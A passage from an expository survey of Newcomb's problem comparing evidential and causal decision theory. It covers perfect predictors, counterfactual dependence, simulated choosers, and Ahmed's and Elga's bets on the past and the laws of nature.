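Levi (2007) replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that he never thought such credences incoherent. He thinks they are useless in deliberation, because the chooser can't use them to calculate expected values. Spohn had argued similarly that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is. Spohn is right about the evidential calculation with a perfect predictor, since q cancels. But Rabinowicz mentions other uses. A person with a low credence in an option can avoid wasting time considering it,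 and changing credences explain why the traveller in Death in Damascus keeps changing his mind.

Levi also rejects Rabinowicz's version of the weak thesis. A fair coin tossed infinitely many times has probability zero of never settling towards half heads, but Levi would not rule that outcome out. He thinks an option can likewise have probability zero and remain a serious possibility. A chooser with P(two-box) = 0 could then still be deliberating about two-boxing, and V(two-box) would be undefined. Lewis's reply therefore needs the claim that deliberators give each option a probability above zero, which is stronger than the claim that they aren't absolutely certain.

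Another critic of the strong thesis is Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*. Liu and Price (2019) set out several of his objections in *Heart of DARCness*. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence in going to Iraq, he can't have one in his wife's worrying either, which seems absurd. Likewise, an agent who can't have a credence about their own choice can't have one about what the opaque box contains. Hájek also objects that credences would vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, without any evidence to justify the change. And a person deliberating usually has better evidence about their own choice than onlookers do, so it would be odd if only the onlookers could have credences about it.

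Liu and Price answer that gaps like these are familiar. A detective who was 75 percent confident that the butler did it finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking it over. Reporting her credence that afternoon as 75 percent would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. They regard deliberation as similar updating, in which people find out what they will do by making up their minds. They also grant that the disagreement is partly about the word "credence", since one could count the detective's old figure as her credence until she replaces it.

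On that understanding, the strong thesis has little bearing on the boxes. The evidential values are the same whether a chooser who hasn't decided keeps some earlier estimate of q or has none. Either way, the chooser needs conditional credences about the box, and these are missing when an act has probability zero.

### Leaving a small chance of each act

The most popular repair is to insist that every act has at least a tiny probability. Pruss (2026) considers this answer to his own puzzle in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, but he is not entirely satisfied with it. The idea is that real people are not perfectly rational, so there is always some chance that they will choose the worse option by mistake.

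Everitt and colleagues build the repair into their model. They admit that the model then differs from reality, because the agent follows a fixed policy but its actions are uncertain in the model.

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides a person into a system that forms beliefs and a system that makes decisions. If the belief system were certain what the decision system would do, comparing the options would become "nonsensical", so he assumes that it is never certain. His reason is that even after a thorough inspection, the decision system might change in the seconds before it acts.

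V(two-box) has a value as long as two-boxing has some positive probability, however small. But that value depends on how the unlikely act comes about. For example, a chooser might be settled on one-boxing but have a one in a million chance that their hand will slip and take both boxes.

| | Predictor foresees slips | Predictor does not foresee slips |
|---|---|---|
| P(full\|two-box) | 0 | 1 |
| V(one-box) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
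| V(two-box) | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

If the predictor foresees slips, it leaves the box empty whenever the chooser is about to take both boxes by mistake, and one-boxing has the higher V, as usual. If it foresees only intentions, it fills the box for a chooser who intends to take one box. That chooser takes both boxes only by slipping, and always finds the million. Two-boxing is then evidence of a full box, and it has the higher V. Making slips rarer doesn't change this, because their probability cancels in the division, just as q did.

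If the predictor foresees a fraction f of the slips, P(full|two-box) = 1 − f, and one-boxing is better when f is above 0.001. If it foresees none, the evidential chooser has reason to take both boxes. But if they settle on two-boxing, the predictor leaves the box empty, and they one-box only by slipping. V(one-box) is then 0 and V(two-box) is 1,000, so they have no reason to change back.

A predictor that misses slips is wrong whenever one happens, so it isn't perfect. It is right 999,999 times in a million, and all its errors occur when the chooser two-boxes, a pattern that Levi's point about overall reliability leaves open. A chooser who is certain that the prediction matches what they actually do, slips included, must use the middle column. The small-chance repair therefore gives the verdict that evidential decision theorists want for the ordinary perfect predictor, provided that the chance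 applies only to the act and not to the match between act and prediction. It doesn't help with the see-through box, because if the predictor foresees slips too, anyone who sees the million can be certain that they won't slip.

In 1983, Jeffrey used the gap between deciding and acting to revise his theory, adding a test of whether an act would still look best to someone who had already decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares interpret his procedure as lowering the chooser's credence in one-boxing to zero, after which the chooser takes both boxes.

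### Deterministic agents and cosmic rays

An act given only a small chance may also be evidence of something that has nothing to do with a predictor. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) looked for a rule to identify the best action for an artificial agent. If the agent and its surroundings are deterministic, an accurate enough description of them gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, which makes it impossible to condition on those actions. One could add some uncertainty about what the agent will do, but they find this unsatisfactory.

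An agent could be almost certain to take a worse action, and take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the evidential calculation may rank the worse action higher. The conditional probability is defined, but it reflects what would have made the agent take the action, not what the action would achieve.

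Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on the example. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she takes the $1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the $100 would then mean that a ray has struck:

V(take $1) ≈ 1

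V(take $100) ≈ 100 − 1,000 = −900

So she takes the $1, and her belief about herself turns out to be true. If she had been almost certain of taking the $100, she would have ranked that option higher and taken it, and that belief would also have been true. A causal chooser takes the $100 in either case, because taking it doesn't cause cosmic rays.

An evidential decision theorist can point out that the agent's belief has to be extreme. If a ray strikes one time in a million, taking the $100 looks worse only when she is more than about 99.999 percent sure that she would take the $1 if no ray struck. If she starts out undecided, a ray is equally likely given either choice, and she takes the $100. It is hard to see what evidence could have persuaded her that she throws away $99 for no reason. But the evidential formula doesn't rule out the belief, and once she has it, her behaviour keeps confirming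 it.

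## What would have been predicted if the chooser had chosen otherwise

A chooser who is certain that the prediction is right can still ask what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The predictor might have foreseen that choice too, or the prediction might have been wrong. The evidential value V is the same in both cases, but the causal value U differs. If the predictor would have foreseen either choice, the causal calculation can also favor one-boxing.

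### Correct, and correct either way

Before a race, a woman writes "Bluebell" on a slip of paper, and Bluebell wins. The slip is actually correct, but it would have been wrong if another horse had won, because it would still have read "Bluebell". A photograph of the finish is counterfactually correct as well, because it would have shown whichever horse came first.

A chooser can be certain that a prediction is correct and still think that it would have been the same if they had chosen otherwise. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, require a perfect predictor that foresees the actual choice and would also have foreseen the other one. They think this second condition is what divides one-boxers from two-boxers. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 believes that the prediction could have been wrong and that one-boxing would have brought nothing, while a one-boxer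 who leaves with the million believes that two-boxing would have brought only $1,000.

Either kind of certainty gives probability zero to outcomes that defy the prediction, so V has its usual values. The stronger assumption changes U because it changes what each act would bring about. As before, q is the chooser's credence in one-boxing.

| | Certain that the prediction is correct, with the box's contents held fixed | Certain that it would have been correct either way |
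|---|---|---|
| V(one-box) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| V(two-box) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| U(one-box) | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000 |
| U(two-box) | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | 1,000 |

A chooser might also be unsure which column applies. Let m be their credence that the box would be full if they one-boxed and empty if they two-boxed. They divide the remaining 1 − m between "full whatever I do" and "empty whatever I do". One-boxing is better by 999,000 if the contents depend on the choice and worse by 1,000 if they don't:

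U(one-box) − U(two-box) = 999,000m − 1,000(1 − m) = 1,000,000m − 1,000

One-boxing therefore has the higher U whenever m is above 0.001. To take both boxes, a causal chooser must be at least 99.9 percent sure that the contents don't depend on the choice. Evidential decision theory favors one-boxing by 999,000 for every value of m, but the causal advice depends on which statements about what "would" happen belong in the calculation.

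### Holding the past fixed

Lewis thought that counterfactuals are vague and that people usually resolve the vagueness by holding the past fixed. The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) illustrates this with a match in *Against Newcomb*. "If the match hadn't been struck, it wouldn't have lit" leaves the past alone and changes what came later. "If the match hadn't lit, it wouldn't have been struck" is a backtracking counterfactual, because it changes the past to fit the supposition. Lewis allowed that some contexts call for backtracking, but he did not think Newcomb's problem was one of them.

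According to Craig, Lewis agrees that "if I take one box, I shall be a millionaire" is true, even when the predictor is infallible. But he thinks the choice should be guided by a different statement, that if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both.

Gibbard and Harper use the example of King Solomon to show what can go wrong with backtracking. Solomon learns that people seldom revolt against charismatic kings, that charisma is purely genetic, and that adultery is a sign of lacking it. Refraining from adultery would be welcome evidence that he has charisma, but it would not give him any. If Solomon backtracked, he would reason that he would have been born charismatic if he refrained, so he would refrain to avoid a revolt. Gibbard and Harper think this would be irrational, and that Newcomb's problem has the same structure.

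Horgan proposed an exception for Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor's accuracy matters more than an exact match with the actual past when comparing possible worlds. On his view, the nearest world in which a one-boxer takes both boxes is one where the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty. Daniel Hunter and Reed Richter had also argued in 1978 that Gibbard and Harper were wrong about which counterfactuals are true and how probable they are.

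Horgan defended the exception by arguing that a chooser who is certain of the prediction can ignore worlds where it is wrong. Levi objected that Horgan had confused the probability of the act given the prediction with the probability of the prediction given the act. With a perfect predictor the difference doesn't matter, since both probabilities are 1. Horgan had also said that the chooser's certainty was independent of how they would choose. Ellery Eells objected that this assumed the backtracking counterfactuals it was meant to support.

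Horgan replied that he meant independence from evidence. In his later essays he calls this act-independent knowledge, which he defines, in a passage quoted by thiagovscoelho, as knowledge the chooser has without relying on any evidence about which act they will perform. He is right that this involves no circularity. In the joint table, the two outcomes with a correct prediction have a combined probability of 1 whatever q is, so a chooser can be certain that the prediction will match their act without having any idea which act they will perform.

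But this kind of certainty doesn't support the counterfactual. Suppose a friend compares the slip of paper with the race result and tells you only that they match. You now know that the slip is right, independently of any evidence about which horse won. You can infer that if Bluebell won, the slip has "Bluebell" on it, and that if Comet won, it has "Comet" on it. But you can't infer that if a different horse had won, the slip would have had a different name on it. The friend's report supports only the first kind of conditional, which Lewis already accepts, and Horgan needs the counterfactual.

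Solomon's case raises the same problem for Horgan if the link between charisma and fidelity is perfect. Solomon could then be certain, without knowing what he will do, that he will either refrain from adultery and be charismatic or commit adultery and be uncharismatic. By Horgan's reasoning, he should ignore every other possibility and refrain. Horgan would have to accept that advice or explain why certainty about genes differs from certainty about predictions.

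thiagovscoelho denies that anyone could have act-independent knowledge of a match. On this view, knowing that the prediction will match the act requires knowing both of them, or else knowing of a mechanism that links their causes. Such a mechanism would either leave nothing to deliberate about or leave the match uncertain. This goes too far, since the friend's report gives you knowledge of a match without telling you either half of it. The friend, however, had to wait for the race to finish. Before the choice, a long record of success can justify high confidence in a match, but it is much harder to see what could justify certainty.

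Horgan eventually called the debate a "hopeless stalemate" because two-boxers can insist that taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more whatever they contain, and he could find no neutral premise to move them. Craig thinks he conceded too much. Since the dispute is over how to read counterfactuals, Craig wants each side to defend its reading without relying on counterfactuals, and only Horgan's argument passes that test. He adds that refusing the test could be disastrous, citing Horgan's version of the problem in which taking both boxes leads to the chooser's death. But if the death follows from the earlier prediction, two-boxers will say that one-boxing would not have prevented it. An argument can also pass Craig's test and still fail, as Horgan's does if certainty that the prediction matches the choice doesn't support the claim that a different choice would have been predicted.

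Two-boxers appeal to a bystander Nozick imagined, a well-wisher who can see into the opaque box through a transparent side and who hopes, whatever she sees, that the chooser takes both boxes. Craig answers that a well-wisher who understood the predictor would not hope for this. If she saw the million, she would be glad that the chooser was about to take one box, and would think that if he took both, the million would not have been there. This reasoning is consistent, but it requires her to treat the money she can see as more easily changed than the accuracy of a prediction.

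### Dependence in game theory

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy build Horgan's kind of dependence into games where players move in turn and see all the earlier moves. Game theorists usually solve these games backwards from the last move, and each player treats the earlier moves as fixed. In one of their examples, Peter can refuse a deal with Mary, which leaves both with 0, or trust her. If he trusts her, she can keep her side of the deal, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him -1.

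On the usual analysis, Mary would cheat if she got the chance, so Peter refuses and both end up with 0. Fourny and colleagues assume instead that the players would have foreseen one another's moves whatever those moves had been. Mary can then reason that if she were to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and refused, leaving her with 0. If she keeps her side, she gets 1. Peter foresees this and trusts her, and both are better off. Fourny and colleagues call such a solution a perfect prediction equilibrium. They prove that every game of this kind has exactly one, as long as no player is indifferent between two outcomes, and that no other outcome is better for both players.

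Mary's reasoning resembles one-boxing with a see-through box, because she can already see that Peter has trusted her. A two-boxer in her place would say that cheating cannot undo his trust. Fourny and colleagues consider Mary and the two-boxer equally rational and say they start from different assumptions. But players can reason well from a false assumption, so proving what follows if the prediction depends on the choice gives no reason to believe that it does.

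Their one argument is that two-boxers confuse causal independence with counterfactual independence. They point out that measurements on a pair of entangled photons can depend on each other although neither causes the other. They explain counterfactual dependence as statistical dependence, a symmetrical relation that ignores the direction of time. But two-boxers already accept that the choice and the prediction are dependent in this sense. They agree that the two are perfectly correlated, which is why they expect to leave with $1,000. The correlation gives the conditional probabilities in V, but it doesn't show that a different choice would have meant a different prediction. The slip of paper and the winning horse are also correlated once the friend has reported a match.

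*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the approach to games in which nobody moves first and the prediction happens "in another room". In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Players who would have foreseen each other's choice, whatever it was, compare only the 2 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection, so they cooperate. A game has at most one equilibrium of this sort, and some have none.

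Fourny notes that people will act this way if they believe others can predict their choices, whether or not others can. That may explain some honest behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is reasonable. He also suggests applying the model to machines that can read each other's code. There the dependence has an ordinary cause, because if a machine ran different code, the others would have read different code.

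### Mackie's cases

How the predictor is always right may determine whether the contents depend on the choice. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, considers several ways the predictor might succeed. He calls the predictor the seer and the chooser the player. He also reduces the large prize to $10,000, but the results below use the usual $1 million.

In the simplest case the seer cheats. The million always starts in the opaque box, but a hidden trapdoor removes it if the player goes for the transparent one. Taking both boxes then causes the million to disappear, so one-boxing maximizes both U and V, and everyone should one-box.

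Backward causation has the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) describes it as causation in which the effect comes before its cause. Leslie (1991) notes that the paradox would disappear if the player knew that one-boxing caused the earlier prediction and that the prediction then led by ordinary causation to the money being in the box.

Wolpert and Benford report in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) that some philosophers have argued that a perfect predictor must involve a time machine. At about the time William Newcomb devised the puzzle, he co-wrote a paper on time machines that use tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. But Nozick worded the problem to exclude backward causation, and a prediction can be certain to be right without it, for example if the seer works by hypnosis.

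This seer decides what to put in the box and then hypnotises the player into making the matching choice. The correlation is as tight as in the trapdoor case, but here the seer's decision causes the act. A player who could break the spell would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, so two-boxing has the higher U. One-boxing still has the higher V, by $999,000, because it is a sure sign that the seer filled the box. The example leaves open whether a hypnotised player really has a choice.

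Finally, the seer may read the player's character, which causes both the prediction and the act. By the time the player faces the boxes, the reading is over and U again favours two-boxing. Before the reading, the player may still be able to become someone who one-boxes, which would cause the seer to fill the box. Mackie thought the best character would be one that fooled the seer by seeming certain to one-box and then changing at the last minute. This couldn't fool a perfect predictor, because it would foresee the change.

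| How the seer is always right | V(one-box), V(two-box) | U(one-box), U(two-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 1,000,000, 1,000 | 1,000,000, 1,000 |
| Backward causation | 1,000,000, 1,000 | 1,000,000, 1,000 |
| Hypnosis | 1,000,000, 1,000 | 1,000,000q, 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
| Reading of character | 1,000,000, 1,000 | 1,000,000q, 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

V is the same in every row, whether the choice empties the box or the empty box leads to the choice. Causal decision theorists consider this the flaw in V. Evidential decision theorists can answer that the player wants money and ends up with the same amount in every row.

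Mackie concluded that the paradox as people intend it describes a situation that "simply cannot occur". It requires a reliable seer, an open choice, and box contents that the choice cannot influence, and he thought that every explanation of the seer's success gives up one of these. But all three can hold if the seer predicts by reading the chooser's character, unless a choice that flows from one's character is not open.

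A player who knows only that the seer has never been wrong must divide their credence among all the mechanisms. If they give the trapdoor and backward causation a combined credence of 1 percent, then m = 0.01 and U favours one-boxing by 9,000. According to Neal, McKay (2004) asked whether a perfectly accurate predictor would give the chooser reason to believe in influence on the past, and turned to cheating as the less troublesome explanation. A New Statesman columnist (2025) reconsidered the puzzle after talking to the philosopher Huw Price, on the grounds that quantum mechanics requires, or at least allows, backward causation. That does little to show that this predictor uses it, but a causal chooser needs a credence of only a little over one in a thousand to change their choice.

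### Foreknowledge

Nozick's concession about a predictor who sees the future also seems to involve backward causation, but Craig argues that God can foreknow the choice without it. If you will one-box tomorrow, "you will one-box tomorrow" is already true today. Your choice makes the statement true, but Craig calls that a semantic relation, not a causal one. God believes all true statements, including this one.

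Craig supports one-boxing with an argument from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. If you were to take both boxes, God would have believed that you would. If you were to take both and God had believed you would, the opaque box would be empty. Therefore, if you were to take both, the opaque box would be empty. The reasoning is valid, but two-boxers reject the first premise for an ordinary predictor, because they deny that the prediction would have been correct either way.

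Foreknowledge supports the premise better than a good record does, because God's belief is about the choice itself, not signs that precede it. The result is still strange, even if the link is called semantic. On Craig's account, a choice today settles what God believed yesterday, and that belief led to money being put in a box. A causal decision theorist might well call this influence on the past and one-box for that reason. Even so, the philosopher Dennis Ahern found the one-boxer's position uncomfortable, because the one-boxer has to say that the boxes held $1,001,000 and that taking both would not have brought it.

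Craig has a further argument if God is infallible by nature and not merely free of error. No possible world then contains a mistaken prediction, so even someone who wants to hold the past fixed cannot find a world with two-boxing and a full box. Imaging on two-boxing must move all the probability to worlds where the box is empty, so U(two-box) is 1,000. A causal decision theorist could object that even if God is infallible, the choice does not cause what is in the box. But they would then have to give weight to an impossible outcome, which is harder to defend than giving weight to one the chooser merely knows will not happen.

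News from the future does not always support the evidential answer. Lewis, whom Gallow quotes, thought that choices made with such news were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". In Gallow's Sticker case, the oracle has announced that the gift with the sticker will turn out to hold the toy. V is higher for putting the sticker on the child's own gift, while U is the same for both gifts.

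Gallow takes the case from Roberts but rejects the conclusion that a child who stickers her own gift would cause Santa to have put the toy there. The argument for that conclusion supposes that she stickers her own gift and it holds the toy. If she had chosen her sister's, the oracle would already have said that the stickered gift holds the toy, so the toy would have been in her sister's gift. Gallow objects that this holds the announcement fixed only because it came before the choice, even though what the oracle foresees depends on the choice. He instead supposes that the past does not influence the child's choice, and concludes that if she had stickered her sister's gift, the toy would still have been in her own and the sticker would have been on the coal.

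If the child had chosen otherwise, the oracle could still have been right, because she would have seen a sticker on the coal and announced that instead. But her being right either way gives the child in Sticker no power over the toy, because Santa did not consult her. If a predictor sees the future and fills the box accordingly, the contents do depend on the choice. A causal chooser can therefore one-box with such a predictor and still not care where the sticker goes.

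### Neal's simulated chooser

Neal's argument from conscious simulation gives causal choosers a reason to one-box that doesn't depend on God or backward causation. He thinks an accuracy of, say, 99.99 percent would require a simulation, because a choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks during a calculation. No one could predict such things from statistics about types of people.

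According to Neal, someone deliberating is equally likely to be the real chooser or the simulated one. The table shows what the real chooser receives, and "you" in the table may be either one.

| | You are real, the simulation one-boxed | You are real, the simulation two-boxed | You are simulated, the real chooser one-boxes | You are simulated, the real chooser two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
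| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The gain depends only on whether you are real or simulated, not on what the other chooser does, so:

U(one-box) − U(two-box) = 1/2 × (−1,000) + 1/2 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this sum. The evidential advantage of one-boxing is 999,000 times the accuracy, which approaches the usual 999,000 as the accuracy approaches 1. This advantage is about twice the causal figure because someone who one-boxes also has evidence that the other chooser will too.

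The calculation assumes, among other things, that a simulation would be conscious. If it would not be, people who know they are conscious also know they are real, and U favours two-boxing as before. The even odds of being simulated matter much less, because a chance of about one in a thousand is enough for U to favour one-boxing.

Neal also assumes that the simulated chooser cares what the real one receives, although the simulation will probably end soon after the choice. Someone who didn't care should decide as if they were real, and taking both boxes would then have the higher U. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a person whose thoughts are almost identical to the real chooser's. At even odds of being real or simulated, one-boxing still has the higher U if a simulated chooser values the real one's dollars at more than a thousandth of their own.

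Neal declines to consider a predictor with an accuracy of exactly 1, because he cannot see how one could exist or how a chooser could be certain of its accuracy. Quantum physics does not allow anyone to copy a person's exact physical state, and he expects that some people's choices would depend on details the copy had missed. A predictor could run an exact duplicate of a program on a digital computer in the same artificial surroundings, but Neal treats that as a separate problem from the one about human choosers.

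Neal argues against the view that the real and simulated choosers are in effect one person who must make one choice, so that the prediction would have been correct either way. In Neal's version, the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and every copy of the chooser may randomise. The best plan is to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983, which yields an expected $1,000,000.08. Occasionally the real chooser takes both boxes while most of the simulations take one, and collects the extra $1,000. The expected gain over always one-boxing is only eight cents, but there would be no gain if the copies had to choose alike.

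A two-boxer can object that simulation changes the problem. In the original, the chooser knows that the prediction has been made and the contents are settled. In Neal's version, the chooser thinks there is an even chance that they are settling the contents now, so the case for one-boxing is the same as in Mackie's trapdoor version. Neal admits that his version may break his own condition that participants know how the set-up works. If it does, he says, no genuine Newcomb problem has a near-perfect predictor. His calculation gives no reason to one-box to someone who is sure of being the real chooser, and for them taking both boxes still has the higher U.

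## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Neal doubts that anyone could predict people perfectly, but a choice can match an earlier fact perfectly without a predictor. Determinism is the view that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens later. If it is true, the laws and the state of the world millions of years ago entail what you will do in the next minute. Someone certain of the laws therefore gives probability zero to some combinations of past and act, such as raising a hand when the past and the laws entail lowering it.

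Such a match can affect a decision if someone offers a bet on the past. Arif Ahmed devised bets of this kind, and many people who are happy to take both boxes find causal decision theory's advice about these bets much harder to accept.

### A bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain of determinism and also believes she is free to take either bet.

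| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | $10 (probability 0) | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | $1 | −$10 (probability 0) |

If Suzie lowers her hand, the past determined that she would, so P is true. If she raises it, P is false. Let d be her credence that she will take Bet 2, which is also her credence in P. Then:

V(Bet 1) = 0 × 10 + 1 × (−1) = −1

V(Bet 2) = 1 × 1 + 0 × (−10) = 1

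U(Bet 1) = d × 10 + (1 − d) × (−1) = 11d − 1

U(Bet 2) = d × 1 + (1 − d) × (−10) = 11d − 10

On the causal calculation, Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 for any value of d. If d = 0.5, Bet 1 is worth $4.50 and Bet 2 is worth −$4.50. The calculation for Bet 1 includes $5 for the chance of winning $10, which Suzie is certain will not happen. The causal theory therefore seems to recommend a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

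It does so because P concerns the distant past, and imaging on an act doesn't change the distant past. Suppose Suzie is in fact going to lower her hand. On Lewis's account, the nearest world in which she raises it has the same history until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, a slight violation of the actual laws, such as one extra neuron firing, and her hand goes up. P is still true in that world because it is about the old state of the world and the *actual* laws, so Bet 1 pays $10.

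Two-boxers expect to gain $1,000, but a hand-raiser expects to lose money, and Ahmed points out that a bookie could take a dollar from her every time she played. He reports that everyone he tried the example on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommended Bet 1. An informal poll is weak evidence about what is rational, but this one means that causalists cannot treat the case as just another Newcomb problem whose answer they already accept. Ahmed adds that only a "space cadet" (Jeffrey's phrase) would believe in a perfect predictor, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

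If Suzie crossed out the two cells with probability zero, she would compare −$1 with $1 and take Bet 2. Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist cannot cross them out, because the causal formula gives those cells positive weight, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed also describes the bets in terms of whether the actual laws continue to hold for the next five minutes. If they hold, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. If they fail, Bet 1 wins $10 and Bet 2 loses $10. Bet 1 is then a bet at ten to one that the laws will fail, and Suzie is certain that they won't. This redescription resembles the evidential theorist's switch from "full" and "empty" to "correct" and "incorrect", and a causalist can object in the same way, because on Lewis's account whether the laws hold varies with the act. But the objection is more awkward here, since few people want to say that the laws of nature depend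 on where Suzie puts her hand.

Giving up determinism does not remove the problem. Suppose the laws make some fact Q about the past 80 percent likely given that Suzie lowers her hand and 20 percent likely given that she raises it. Raising now pays $3 if Q is true and −$1 if it is false, while lowering pays $1 and −$3. The evidential values are:

V(raise) = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.20

V(lower) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.20

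Raising is $2 better in each column, so the causal theory recommends it. In this version, no outcome has probability zero and Suzie is no longer certain to lose, but the theory still recommends the bet she expects to lose.

### A bet on the laws

Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a second case of Ahmed's, in which the chooser either affirms or denies a deterministic theory L. The chooser cares only about saying something true, which has utility 1, while saying something false has utility 0. Suppose first that the chooser is certain that L is true.

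| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm L | 1 | 0 (probability 0) |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 (probability 0) |

Here the zero probabilities fill a whole column, so V(affirm) = 1 and V(deny) = 0. The causal values depend on s, the chooser's credence that they will affirm L. If they are going to affirm it, denying it would have required a small miracle. L would then have been false and the denial true. If they are going to deny L, affirming it would have required a miracle, so the affirmation would have been false. Therefore:

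U(affirm) = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s

U(deny) = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s

The causal theory is indifferent between affirming and denying something the chooser is certain of.

In the version that Kment discusses, the chooser is not quite certain of L, and the tie can then break in favour of denial. Suppose they are 99 percent confident of L and, independently, 90 percent confident that they will affirm it. Suppose also that if L is false, it has already failed somewhere in the past, so nothing the chooser does now could make it true. Affirming L would be truthful only if L is true and they are going to affirm it, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Denying L would be truthful in that case and also whenever L is false, which has a total probability of 0.891 + 0.01 = 0.901. The evidential values are 0.99 for affirming and 0.01 for denying.

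A causalist could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary with the act. This gives the intuitive answer to both bets, since on this view Suzie would have had a different past if she had raised her hand, and L would have been true whatever the chooser did. But Kment describes a bet that is a problem for this theory too. It has the same payoffs as Billy's, but is on the proposition that yesterday's *actual* state, together with whatever laws hold, rules out raising an arm. Anyone who holds the laws fixed will think this proposition has the same truth value whichever act they perform, so they will raise their arm and lose $1.

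In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz explains the underlying difficulty. If the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle the choice, so we cannot vary the choice while holding both fixed. Yet it seems we should hold both fixed, because we have no causal control over either.

### Elga's challenge

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2022) turns Ahmed's cases into a dilemma for a much wider class of theories. He asks whether someone who cares only about speaking the truth and is confident of a deterministic theory must say "yes" when asked if the theory is true. He also asks whether a person must take two boxes when doing so causally dominates. Causalists feel pressure to answer yes to both questions, but Elga proves that no "suppositional" theory can do so.

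A suppositional theory evaluates an act by supposing that the chooser performs it and averaging the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by the resulting probabilities. Conditioning and imaging are two ways of supposing an act, and Elga's proof also covers others.

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out the proof using two problems with the same pair of acts, raising a hand and not raising it. The chooser is confident that a deterministic theory, D, is true. In the first problem, raising the hand wins a prize if D is true, and not raising it wins the same prize if D is false. In the second, raising the hand is one-boxing and not raising it is two-boxing. The opaque box is full if H is true, where H is the proposition that the world's initial conditions lead, under D, to raising the hand.

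If D and H are both true, the chooser raises their hand. If D is true and H is false, they don't. It would be a contradiction for them to do otherwise in either case. Imaging can give positive probability to an outcome that the chooser has ruled out, but Elga assumes that no way of supposing an act gives positive probability to these contradictions.

Suppose a theory keeps D 99 percent probable whichever act the chooser supposes. In the first problem, it will recommend betting on D, which is the intuitive answer. But if the chooser supposes raising their hand, H must be true if D is, so the box is at least 99 percent likely to be full. If they suppose not raising it, the box is at most 1 percent likely to be full. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is worth at least $990,000 and two-boxing at most $11,000, so the theory recommends one-boxing.

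The general proof needs four probabilities:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing the hand is raised | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing it is not raised | 0 | d | e | f |

The theory favours betting on D only if a > d + f. It favours two-boxing however small the sum in the transparent box only if a + b ≤ d, since otherwise one-boxing would make the million more likely and a small enough sum would not compensate. Together, the two conditions give d + f < d − b, so b + f would have to be negative, which is impossible for probabilities.

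Elga concludes that causalists must answer no to one of his questions or abandon suppositional theories. Evidential decision theorists already answer no when asked whether to take both boxes. Causalists who hold the past fixed must give up the intuitive answer about the law, and those who hold the laws fixed must take only one box in this version of Newcomb's problem.

### Kment and the facts that a decision does not affect

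Kment agrees with causalists that causation matters to decisions but thinks they give it the wrong role. On his principle, a chooser who is certain of a fact that their decision does not affect should remain certain of it when supposing any of the acts. In Billy's bet, Suzie is certain that P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. The laws guarantee this and her decision does not affect them, so she should remain certain of it when she supposes either act. Raising her hand is then worth −1 and lowering it is worth 1.

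Kment applies the principle generally by evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts, including the past and the laws. The result is a mixture of the two decision theories. A chooser who is certain that the unaffected facts determine the act should use V, one who is certain that they leave it open should use U, and one who is unsure should take a weighted average of the two.

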